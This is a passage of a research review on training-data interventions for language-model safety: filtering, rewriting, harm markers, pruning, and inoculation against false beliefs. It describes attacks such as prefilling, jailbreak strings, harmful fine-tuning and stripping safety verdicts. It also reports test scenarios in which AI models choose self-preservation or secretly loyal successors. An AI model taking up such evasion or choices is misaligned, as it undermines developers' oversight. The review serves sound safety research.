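Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned a shortcut. Medical words were unfamiliar to it, so it could refuse health questions by distinguishing words it had trained on from those it hadn't. That is much easier than judging whether something is toxic. A remark such as "people like you always ruin a neighbourhood" contains only common words, all of which will have appeared in harmless sentences in the filtered training text. On this account, their result is consistent with those of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues, because removing toxicity doesn't leave the clear boundary for refusal training that removing a subject does.

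Rathi and Radford found further support for the explanation when they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see which distinctions it contained. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model did, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. But the filtered models had trouble separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

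A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous questions within it. A model trained without virology texts might refuse a question about how a vaccine works as readily as one about how to grow a virus. This may not matter much, because the model could not answer either question reliably. Filtered models that don't refuse such questions tend to write confident nonsense, which is worse than refusing.

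The problem is more serious when a user pastes a virology paper into the prompt, because the model can then give a useful answer. If the model's refusals depend on unfamiliar words, they may also be least reliable in this case, because the paper explains those words. Rathi and Radford tested refusals with ordinary questions, without pasted documents or jailbreaks. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it lacks knowledge of, but we don't know how brittle those refusals are.

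They also expect that filtering could be useful for propensities, for example by removing stories about AI systems that behave badly. But if their explanation is right and refusal training worked well because the missing words were unfamiliar, it may not work as well for a tendency that a model can express in everyday language.

### Can a model recognise harm without being able to produce it?

The argument for exposure assumes that recognising harm and producing it depend on much the same learning. If they do, a developer who wants a model to recognise abuse may have to accept that it can also write abuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They deleted the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers and checked whether it could still recognise harm.

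To find those weights, they first collected harmful answers from a version of the model that could no longer refuse. They then gave every weight *W* a score:

importance = *W* × (gradient of the error on the harmful answer with respect to *W*)

The score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, which gives a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, so the error on the harmful answer rises by about 0.1 (−0.5 × −0.2), which makes that answer roughly 10% less probable. A strongly negative score therefore means that the weight helps the model write harmful answers.

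The researchers zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

They then tested whether the models could still write harmful answers, classify requests as harmful or harmless, and explain why. The table gives results for two of the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion.

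| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests it called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests it called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of its explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions it answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

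The models almost entirely lost the ability to write harmful answers but kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm. Llama still became considerably worse at recognising harm, wrongly calling about a third of harmless requests harmful.

These figures also depend on prefilling, in which the tester writes the first few words of the model's reply to stop it from refusing. Without prefilling, both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen refused 91% of requests to say whether something was harmful. The models could still recognise harm, but an ordinary user would have had trouble getting them to do so.

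A model can also be good at producing harm but poor at recognising it. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights involved in refusing, the models wrote harmful answers more readily and became worse at explaining harm. With the more drastic of two methods, Qwen classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful. Asked why a request for help with pirating software was harmful, it replied that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Exposure to harmful text that teaches a model one of these abilities therefore doesn't guarantee the other.

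The researchers could remove the weights behind the models' willingness and ability to write harmful answers with fairly little damage to other capabilities. When they tried to remove the weights behind factual knowledge in the same way, other capabilities declined too. This fits the view that knowledge and propensity call for different defences.

Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, although the answers were often vaguer and less useful than the original models' answers. Pruning had therefore not removed what the models had learned from harmful material, which makes it a poor substitute for filtering when an attacker has the weights.

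### What pruning cannot settle

The pruning study shows that a model can still recognise harm after losing the ability to produce it. But every model in the study had learned from harmful text before the researchers pruned it, so the study doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise harm without such text.

The separation between the two abilities also seems to come from later training. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after training that included safety. They could remove 92% of the harmfulness from the finished version of Llama, but only 48% from the base version, with only a small loss of accuracy on trivia. Across saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, the separation became much stronger after preference training. When the researchers disabled refusals and allowed a somewhat larger loss on trivia, pruning removed 39% of the harmfulness before that stage and 94%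 after it. They caution that a controlled experiment is needed to confirm the cause.

Preference training also gained more from the 4chan text than the other kinds of fine-tuning did. Both results may mean that preference training reorganises what a model has learned about harm, and a model exposed to harmful text would have more of that knowledge to reorganise. No experiment has tested that connection.

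A direct test would give the same safety training to models pretrained with and without harmful text, then compare how well they recognise harm under attack. The closest experiment is by Longpre and colleagues, whose strictly filtered models still detected most toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. However, fine-tuning exposed the models to toxic text, and the filter had left some in the pretraining data. A model probably does need some exposure to harmful text to recognise it, but much of that exposure can come during fine-tuning, with more mistakes on the hardest cases.

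## Is harmful text better removed from pretraining or rewritten with context?

A developer who fears that filtering out harmful text will leave a model naive about harm can have another language model rewrite the text so that it covers the same subject but explains what is wrong. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues compared rewriting with filtering and found that a model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on ordinary web text.

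That result, like most of the evidence on rewriting, is about how a model tends to behave. In the one experiment here where the harm came from what the model knew, rewriting did worse than filtering.

### How Safety Pretraining works

The method starts by scoring web documents for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5. Maini and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 score 10,000 examples and used them to train a small classifier. The classifier and a larger language model then each scored every document. The researchers kept the higher score because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

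They then treated documents differently according to their scores:

- Documents that scored 0 stayed in the training data unchanged.
- For documents that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. These had to explain why the subject was sensitive, and each sentence had to be safe to read on its own.
- Documents that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. A page of fake bank emails, for example, might become a conversation in which a student asks for one and a teacher offers to explain how to spot them.
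- The language model also turned these conversations into articles about the moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

The last step exposes the model to labelled harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at about 5% of positions in harmful passages, chosen at random, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the probability it assigns to the marker serves as a built-in warning of harmful text.

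A search method called SafeBeam uses that warning when the model writes. It tracks several possible continuations at once and, at each step, checks how likely the model is to produce the marker next in each one. Suppose four continuations have marker probabilities of 20%, 8%, 1% and 0.2%. SafeBeam drops the first two, then chooses between the others by how probable their text is.

### What each step added

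Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. Before any safety training, they gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The attack success rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for one trained with the full method.

All the models then received the same fine-tuning, including examples of refusals. Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rates after this fine-tuning as near zero. They also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled in the next stage, which would put it at about 10% before that stage.

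That next stage was benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. It is the only stage for which they give a figure for each combination.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
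| The same, plus markers in harmful text | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues attribute the safe-only model's poor result to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, which left it without having learned how to respond to them. That can't be the whole explanation, because every model was trained on harmful requests and jailbreaks during safety fine-tuning, before the test. Keeping only the documents that scored 0 also removes a lot of ordinary knowledge about war, crime and illness, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge can make a model less capable. A difference of five percentage points between two models is also small enough that another training run might change it.

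Rewriting brought a larger improvement, 10.2 points over the safe-only model. But some of this could come from the clear, instructive style of the new text, since no model in the comparison was trained on the same amount of rewritten *harmless* text. The next two steps, refusals and moral education, add examples of good behaviour more than exposure to harm. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but its 5.1 points were the smallest improvement of any step in the table.

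The markers brought the largest improvement, 11.6 points, and they worked much better in pretraining than in fine-tuning. When Maini and colleagues trained a model on ordinary web text and introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%. This is the best evidence in the paper for teaching a model about harm early. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch SafeBeam off and remove whatever protection depends on it.

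Mathematics training is also a mild test, because nobody in this experiment was trying to break the models' safety. The figures measure how well safe behaviour survives accidental damage, not a deliberate attack.

### When should the safety data start?

Maini and colleagues' comparison with raising children suggests that difficult subjects should come after simpler ones, but their method used the rewritten text and refusals from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether introducing them later would help.

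The experiment compared four models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the rewritten text, refusals and markers from the start. Two trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then received the same material. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate on each test.

| Test | Best start with ordinary writing | Best start with SafeBeam |
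|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreak strings found by computer search | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper's first version (January 2026) concluded in its abstract that earlier starts generally made models more robust. The revised version concludes that early and late starts help on different tests, which fits the detailed results better. SafeBeam relies on the link between the marker and harmful text, so it makes sense that more practice with the marker helps. Sam and colleagues found that models with an early start also separated safe from harmful text more clearly in their internal activity.

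The advantage of an early start disappeared under Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and this result is harder to explain. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these strings much better than the one that started at 0%, while the starting point made no noticeable difference without SafeBeam.

Starting early also gives a model more safety data in total, and Sam and colleagues did not correct for this. The extra data could explain why an early start helped on some tests, but not why a later start sometimes did better.

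The model trained only on safe text was again the least safe before fine-tuning, at least with ordinary writing. This agrees with the earlier result but is not an independent replication, because the two studies share datasets and several researchers. The researchers measured variation by sampling repeatedly from each model, which does not show how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

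### Removing text about AI

A developer may also worry about how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to expect this of AI might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, using a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. They tried filtering text about AI out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

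Their keyword filter removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a technical term such as "large language models" or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000. It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". In total, it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios to measure behaviour. Each had an acceptable option and a misaligned one, which went against what the developers wanted. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned options were tempting because they offered things useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

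Tice and colleagues also tried adding text. For each of 2,671 scenarios, other language models wrote thousands of articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a similar choice. In one set, the AI makes the acceptable choice and the text explains why it rejected the alternative, while in the other set it makes the misaligned choice. Each set made up about 1% of the training data for the models trained on it. They generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, to check whether the effect carried over to new ones.

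The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on conversations, then preference training. The post-training figures come from tests in which the model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before post-training | Before, new scenarios | After post-training | After, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
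| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AI added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered, with misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of well-behaved AI without any filtering cut them to 9%. Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering by more than half, from 13.8 points to 5.8, and the advantage of the added examples by about a third, from 35.5 points to 24.2. With other prompts, the remaining advantage ranged from 4 to 10 points for filtering and from 22 to 29 for the added examples.

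The filter's effect may be smaller than it looks. A model that guesses between the two options scores 50%. So does one that always picks the first, because Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of its 45% may reflect that bias rather than a preference for misbehaviour. Before post-training, the filtered model gave *more* answers that suggested traits such as psychopathy than the unfiltered model did in a separate personality test. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model was closer to guessing because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

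The model in the last row of the table, trained on stories of misbehaving AI, started out worst, but surprisingly, after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered and filtered models. This resembles the finding by Li, Chen and colleagues that models trained on some 4chan text responded better to preference training. But the benefit appeared only when the bad examples were included throughout pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end, the models chose the misaligned option about 42% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model. The model in the table had also started to improve before post-training, while it was still being trained on stories of misbehaving AI, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

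Good examples worked well even when added late. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 9.4% after post-training, almost the same as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth of the text. The type of example mattered more than the timing. Fiction with friendly AI characters was much less effective than documents about the kinds of high-stakes decisions in the test. The main drawback was that average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

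### How easily can later training undo good examples?

Tice and colleagues tested whether further training on harmless data would undo the effect. They fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and computer code, and each model's rate of misaligned choices changed little. However, none of that material encouraged different behavior.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried fine-tuning data that contradicts the added documents. Their models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, played a dispatcher who decides which ship to send on a trading voyage. They first trained each model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-trading rules even when it costs them money. They then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter.

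When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. The rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

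This collapse makes sense because the other 98% of the examples fitted either motive, so only the 164 showed the model which to follow when the two conflicted. A model fine-tuned on many clear examples of good behaviour might not change so easily. But real fine-tuning data is likely to contain some examples of bad behaviour, and Baines and colleagues found that small amounts of such data also outweighed the documents in their smaller models.

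The documents also only partly taught the rules that fine-tuning left out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and 19% of the time if it had not. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules with general descriptions of the rules.

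Choosing ships is very different from helping with a crime, and no one has run the same test on the models from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining*. Both methods rely partly on examples of good behaviour, so fine-tuning on a small number of contradictory examples is an obvious attack to try.

### Knowledge, propensity and the case for filtering

The results of *Safety Pretraining* seem to conflict with those of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering protected models better than any later defence. O'Brien and colleagues think their distinction between knowledge and propensity explains the difference. On their view, a model may need some understanding of harm to avoid harmful behaviour, but it doesn't need dangerous facts to avoid revealing them.

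They tested the hypothesis's claim about propensities by attacking two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary web text and one on filtered text. Both had already received safety fine-tuning. The attacks included putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt, interfering with the models' internal activity, and fine-tuning them for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful examples. Another language model judged their answers to 250 new requests.

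The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the ordinary one, and much more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt. The other attacks did not easily succeed against either model. Adding circuit breaking made both models more robust, so their size alone did not explain the weakness.

These results support the hypothesis, but they come from one pair of small models. The judge rated both whether the model had tried to comply and how successful its answer was, so the scores partly reflect knowledge as well as propensity to comply. O'Brien and colleagues did not attack the models trained on rewritten text and refusals, so their experiment shows a weakness of filtering but does not show that rewriting would have held up better.

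Filtering can change a model's propensities, so a strict version of the hypothesis, that it has no effect on them, is wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, a measure of propensity, by 14 points before post-training. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested also made models write less toxic text.

But O'Brien and colleagues claimed only that filtering does not give *durable* protection against harmful propensities. Tice and colleagues measured which option a model chose without pressure towards the bad one. They did not test jailbreaks, harmful examples in the prompt or harmful fine-tuning, so their results can't settle that claim. The filtered model kept its lower rate of bad choices through harmless fine-tuning, which counts slightly against the claim, but it had already lost most of its advantage by then.

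The size of the effect does fit the distinction. The filters in the two studies removed similar shares of the pretraining documents, 9.3% for AI and 8.4% for biology. Models trained with the biology filter did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, while those trained with the AI filter still made misaligned choices nearly a third of the time. One likely reason is that a model can learn about self-preservation and deceit from novels about people, but not about how a particular virus spreads.

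### When rewriting preserves the dangerous fact

The hypothesis also implies that rewriting is a poor way to deal with dangerous knowledge, because a careful rewrite keeps the facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Beyond Safe Data*. They invented a small medical world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause good or bad outcomes, and trained 135-million-parameter models on sentences about it.

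In this world, it is acceptable to say that drug B causes heart failure, because a patient may need to know about side effects. It is harmful to use the same fact in reverse, by naming drug B to someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person.

The researchers removed the harmful sentences from one model's training data. For another, they rewrote those sentences to say that causing the outcome was dangerous. After safety training, all the models refused direct requests for harm. In separate tests, they then wrote the first word of the model's answer for it and fine-tuned the models on harmless data.

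| Treatment of the training data | Attack success rate when the tester starts the answer | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All sentences about bad outcomes removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than filtering on both tests, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found. The rewritten sentences still linked each drug to the harm it causes, so once an attacker got past the refusal, the model could give the answer. In the tests that Maini and colleagues used, a model could often fail just by complying.

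Filtering also had a weakness, because the model could work out many of the harmful sentences it had never seen by reversing the acceptable ones. Removing every mention of a bad outcome solved this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Filtering out knowledge therefore works only if the model cannot infer it from the remaining text. That is easier to achieve for an obscure laboratory method than for a drug's side effects, which any honest medical reference has to list.

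The last row of the table shows a method that Li, Tang and colleagues call Safety Reflection Pretraining. After every passage of up to about 100 words, a small classifier adds a verdict on whether the passage is safe. The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates text, and to stop when a verdict is "unsafe". In the invented world, this gave far lower attack success rates than filtering alone, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

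The method also worked on real web text. A model with 1.7 billion parameters resisted several kinds of attack, including harmful fine-tuning, better than an ordinary model of the same size. It also did better than the released model from *Safety Pretraining* when the researchers started the answer for it or added an optimised string to the request. That comparison is rough because the two models had different training data and fine-tuning. Part of the benefit comes from fine-tuning, since the researchers added verdicts to the fine-tuning examples too.

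Like the markers in *Safety Pretraining*, the verdicts label text without removing it or explaining what is wrong with it. Their protection also depends on the model continuing to write them. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that attackers could use the model and a fine-tuning service but didn't have the model's weights. An attacker with the weights could block the verdicts as the model writes, and the experiments don't show how much protection would remain.

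## Does a model shown refuted falsehoods learn the refutation or the falsehood?

Unlike markers and verdicts, refuted exposure gives the model the reasons a text is wrong, as McGuire's refutational texts did for his students, so it is the closest test of inoculation theory on a language model. The results depend on what the model is trained to write. Models get better at rejecting falsehoods, including new ones, when they are trained to answer false claims with corrections. But models trained to predict a false story surrounded by warnings tend to learn the story as true.

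Most of this evidence is about false beliefs, which are closer to propensities than to dangerous knowledge. In these studies, a model counts as believing a claim if it answers questions as though the claim were true.

### Fine-tuning on claims and corrections

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", which is based on inoculation theory. A developer collects fact-checked false claims, labels each one as false, pairs it with a correction, and makes these pairs 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data. The developer stores the claims apart from factual data so that nobody later mistakes them for facts. The claims should cover many subjects and styles, to teach the model to recognise common features of misinformation, such as invented citations and questions that assume a falsehood.

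Raza and colleagues tested this on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims left out of the training data, up from 45.8%.

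For one of the models, Raza and colleagues varied the share of claims and corrections.

| Share of training data | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Some of the protection extended to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones. McGuire also found that refutation worked best against the arguments it covered.

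Raza and colleagues do not report how often the models rejected *true* claims, and a model that called everything false would score 100% on the rejection test. The gain on TruthfulQA suggests that the models did not simply become more likely to reject any claim, but it does not test this directly. Raza and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the improvement could come from fine-tuning in general.

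Kanaan, Lee and colleagues included that second comparison in *Beyond Belief* (2026), in an experiment on false messages that ask for an action, such as a payment. They trained copies of two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action, and gave other copies the same amount of training on genuine notices only. They then tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) carried out the harmful action 77.5% of the time before training, 97.2% after training on genuine notices only, and 27.3% after training on both kinds. For Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the figures were 86.8%, 98.7% and 15.5%.

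Training on safe examples alone therefore made both models easier to deceive. But after exposure, Gemma completed only 83.9% of genuine requests, compared with 99.3% for the copies trained only on genuine notices. Exposure also protected the models less when the researchers did not first ask them to rate each message's credibility. Without that step, Llama still carried out 70.9% of the harmful actions, and its results varied so much between training runs that the remaining benefit could be due to chance.

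### Negation Neglect

Other researchers have found that models can learn a falsehood from documents that clearly say it is false. This work uses synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of realistic articles and reports that treat an invented claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each claim. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

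Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning would stop a model from believing a claim. At the top of every document, they put a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The models understood the notices, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

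In 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested stronger warnings and named the effect Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on documents about it. Several sentences before and after each document said that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

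They then asked the model 50 questions about each claim, in four formats. Some questions were open-ended, some had a gap to fill in a sentence, and others challenged the claim to check that the model was not merely repeating it. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
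| Training on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

Training without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and warnings reduced that rise by only 3.8 points, or about 4%. McGuire's refutations prevented 89% of the damage when they covered the same arguments as the attack.

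Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The effect also appeared in two models from other developers, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. When documents described a claim as fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief rate also rose, from 12% to more than 97%.

Stating the true version helped much more, although the models still believed the more plausible claims fairly often. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. The 7% result came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. In open-ended answers the model denied that he was one, but it still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in his job, because the documents had taught it to associate his name with the word. When the researchers stopped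 training the model to predict words about dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

### What each format teaches the model to write

Both sets of results can be right because the training behind each rewards different things. The table shows how the microwave hoax from the first section might appear in each format.

| Format | Example | What the model practises writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and correction | The prompt claims that a microwave oven can charge a phone. The answer says that this is false, because the oven produces heat and sparks. | The correction |
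| Document with warnings | "The following report is false. Thousands of commuters now charge their phones in a microwave oven. The report above is false." | The warnings and the hoax |
| Denial within the sentence | "A microwave oven cannot charge a phone." | The denial |

A model trained on the document with warnings has to predict "in a microwave oven" after "charge their phones". This raises the probability of the hoax when the warning is present, but a user who later asks how to charge a phone quickly will not include the warning. Nothing in the training stops the hoax from becoming more probable without it too. When the document instead states a claim and then corrects it, training raises the probability of the correction given the claim, which is almost exactly what the later test measures.

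The conversational format alone does not protect the model. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which the assistant affirmed the false claim, with a notice that the claim was false. The notice again helped only with absurd claims. What the model learns seems to depend on whether the answer itself asserts or rejects the falsehood.

One kind of conversation did prevent belief altogether. Each example began with an instruction that stated the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model could copy the falsehood from the instruction and so had little need to store it in its weights. A short, unpublished test by Mayne and colleagues is consistent with this. They described the claim in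 the user's message and trained the model to write an entire false document in reply, but did not train it to predict the description. The model did not come to believe the claim.

Mayne and colleagues argue that training has a bias towards representing claims as true, which would explain why a model does not learn that a story is false even when every document says so. They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained a model on documents that repeatedly warned that the claim was false, and on answers to 150 questions about it. Every answer either denied the claim or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents without treating the claim as true. Its average prediction error on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the 150 answers.

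The model could predict the documents equally well whether or not it believed the falsehoods, so the documents gave it no reason to prefer belief. But when Mayne and colleagues removed the 150 answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly. They don't know where the bias toward belief comes from.

The second phase also raises the question of whether model immunization would last through further training. The effect of the 150 answers, which worked much like Raza and colleagues' corrections, faded once training continued without them. That was a demanding test, because the later training consisted entirely of documents telling the false story. Raza and colleagues suggest "booster" training to deal with new false claims, but their experiments included no further training, so we don't know how long the protection would last.

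The studies also used different kinds of falsehood. Raza and colleagues chose well-known claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and the models may have learned the correct answers in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning mainly had to teach them to use what they knew. Mayne and colleagues trained each model on many documents about one invented event, which repeated the falsehood far more often.

### When the warning is about behaviour

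Negation Neglect can directly affect how a model tends to behave. Mayne and colleagues wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaved badly, and began each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. They trained the model on these conversations as documents, so it learned to predict the whole text, including the bad answers.

A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, trained on conversations with warnings, behaved badly about as often as one trained on the same conversations without them. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training data, and it did not appear in every model the researchers tried. The result still suggests that labelling harmful examples is not enough to make them safe to train on, especially if the model is trained to write the harmful part.

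Another research team changed how a model learns from a document instead of changing the document. They trained a small add-on module to edit each update to the model's weights, so that the model would treat whatever it learned as fiction. Models trained this way identified false claims as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained on documents with labels. The effect persisted through further training that pushed the model back towards the claim. The team hopes developers could use the method to train models on examples of bad behaviour without teaching them to behave that way, but the results so far are about factual claims.

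### Warnings and refutations in the prompt

A warning affects models much more when it is in the prompt than when it is in their training data, as the 15.3% belief rate shows. Two 2026 studies tested whether inoculation works there.

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on identifying disinformation. Each model first explained whether a text showed any of five possible motives, such as undermining trust in public institutions. The researchers then gave the model its own analysis and a warning that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked for a verdict.

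They scored the verdicts with F1, which is high only if a model catches most of the disinformation without wrongly flagging much credible text. Across five English datasets, the average score rose from 0.716 to 0.778, an increase of about 9%. In six other languages, it rose from about 0.69 to 0.83, an increase of 20%. Scores improved more for articles than for social media posts, perhaps because articles contain more evidence of intent. But an analysis of motives is not a refutation, so the experiment tests only part of McGuire's theory.

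Kanaan and colleagues tested warnings and refutations separately, and measured models' actions as well as their credibility ratings. They gave five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and similar matters. Each prompt began with an unrelated message, a short warning about misinformation, or a warning with misleading examples and refutations of them. The model then rated a notice's credibility, after which the user asked it to carry out the notice's instructions with simulated tools. For the figures in the table, the refuted examples had the same style as the false notices.

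| Model | Harmful actions with unrelated message | With warning | With warning and refuted examples | Genuine requests completed with no added message | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

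The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3, and adding the refuted examples did not reduce them further. Inoculation theory would predict the opposite, since it attributes much of the protection to the refutation. The warning also made some models less useful. Gemini 3.6 Flash benefited most from it, but the share of genuine requests it completed fell from 89% to 48%.

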